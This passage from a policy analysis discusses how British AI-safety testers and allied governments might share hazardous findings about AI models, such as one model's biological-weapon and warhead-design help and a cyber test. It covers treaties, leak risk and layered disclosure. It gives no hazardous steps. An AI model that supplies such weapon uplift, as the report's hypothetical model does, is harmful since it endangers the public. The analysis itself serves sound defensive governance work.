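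The 1958 agreement and UKUSA don't fit either. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from making these weapons or helping anyone else make them, but it provides no secret channel for warnings. A general security agreement of 1961 requires Britain and the United States to protect each other's classified information but doesn't require either to share any. AISI could send the report to CAISI under the 2024 memorandum if Heron's developer agreed and CAISI had staff and computers that could receive it. AISI could try to reach Canada through the Five Eyes channels in the Cabinet Office announcement.

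Few people on those channels could judge whether Heron's solution would work in a laboratory. Better judges would be the defence scientists in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia who have worked together on protection against biological weapons for decades. Health agencies and companies that make DNA to order would also need to know something, and many of their staff have no security clearance. Officials could give a DNA company a list of orders to check without explaining why, but a very short list might reveal the method, and a long one would delay a lot of legitimate research.

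It is hard to say how long the finding would stay secret. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. AISI had also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool will not delay others as long.

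The weakest step is the first handover, because AISI could spend weeks finding someone in Washington who can receive the report.

| | Warhead information | Zero Energy | Biological help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The US government controls the information and the developer controls the model | AISI controls the test, OpenAI the models, and software makers the repairs | AISI controls the study and the developer controls the model |
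| Legal basis for sharing | Article II of the 1958 agreement | No known duty; cyber agencies share by choice, within OpenAI's contract | No dedicated treaty; the 2024 memorandum or a security channel, by choice |
| Permitted recipients | Named, cleared people in Britain | Everyone for the result; cyber agencies and software makers for details | Cleared scientists, if the developer's contract allows it |
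| Likely secrecy | Years for a confirmed design | None for the result; four to six months before open models catch up | Unknown, perhaps until a comparable model appears |
| Weakest step | Using the finding to make a developer act | Getting organisations to protect themselves | Finding someone who can receive it |

The law is strongest for warhead information, which outsiders would struggle to check or use anyway, and weakest for biology, where the vulnerability can't be fixed.

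### What exclusion costs

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU states use much of the same software and encryption as the Five Eyes countries. The encryption warning shows what depending on public information can be like. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was responding to recent publications by AI companies and American agencies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026). On 3 December, the BSI judged from the information it had that there was no immediate, large-scale danger. *BSI fordert raschen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (Rinke, 2026) adds that the agency could not rule out a danger in the foreseeable future.

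Reuters' *L'agence allemande chargée de la cybersécurité préconise une transition rapide* reports that BSI was also looking into claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, one of the most widely used forms of encryption. NCSC could at least compare a claim like that with what the Americans had told it. BSI may have had a private briefing too, but it didn't mention one. Matthew Prince, who runs the American internet company Cloudflare, did mention one, writing that his company had learned of something important and could not yet give all the details.

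The European Commission said it shared the American concerns and assessment, according to *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (Bangla Mirror, 2026). Without the evidence, the Commission would have had to trust Washington's account. Secrecy also left room for rumours. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

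Excluding a government can also make a secret less safe. Suppose five outside teams can run a model comparable to Heron, and each has a 10% chance a year of finding the waterworks flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it within a year is 41%. If one team belongs to the Japanese government and the allies bring it into the arrangement, the chance that at least one of the other four finds the flaw is 34%. At the leak rates discussed earlier, telling 100 Japanese officials and testers would add between 0.04 and 2.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a leak.

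On those numbers, including Japan makes the secret safer. But the advantage almost disappears if 50 teams are searching, and a country with no capable testers would only add to the risk of a leak. A Japanese government team that found the flaw on its own might keep quiet or report it to the manufacturer, so the allies would gain less than the figures suggest.

If Korean testers found a flaw in software that American power companies use, they would also have less reason to tell Washington quickly, because it had kept similar findings from them.

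The best argument for keeping the group small is that every new member adds computers and people that a spy can target. The European Commission suffered an AI-assisted attack in October, which is a reason to warn it about new attack methods but also to hesitate before sending it a working one. But attackers using AI have recently targeted the Canadian government and a British government department too, so membership of Five Eyes doesn't guarantee security.

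### Releasing findings in layers

As with NATO's nuclear agreements, the allies could tell other states part of what they know. Headline results would go to every government, test methods to partner institutes, and hazardous details only to cleared people who need them.

Zero Energy suits this well. AISI has already published the result and could give trusted institutes a copy of the test network to check when open-weight models catch up with Astra. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in 2026, would be a natural place to agree on the terms. The main risk is that a copy reaches a developer who trains a model on it. That matters less now that two models have beaten the test, though AISI would want to keep the next version to itself for a while. The transcripts would go only to cyber agencies and the companies that can repair the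 software.

Biology needs a stricter middle layer because the tasks themselves can be dangerous. AISI could tell Singapore's testers how many volunteers it used, what each group could consult and how the experts marked the plans, without naming the virus or describing the steps involved. Singapore could then judge whether the study was sound and run its own version with a safer organism.

Even a bare announcement that Heron gives correct warhead design details would show every hostile state which model to ask and that it can trust the answers. Governments outside the 1958 agreement should probably hear only that Heron needs stronger safeguards, and perhaps not until the developer has added them.

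A warning also needs to give people something they can do. When NSA published its encryption warning, it told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, without saying that any of them was broken. Officials could use such a list to get rid of a weak method without identifying it. But organisations also spend money replacing methods that work, and they may delay if nobody explains the urgency. Upgrading won't protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

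Other states are more likely to accept this if they receive the protective advice at the same time as Five Eyes members. The innermost layer also needn't match Five Eyes membership. Britain and Japan have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2013, so a few cleared Japanese specialists could read a hazardous finding under it. Britain would still have to ask Washington before sharing an American finding.
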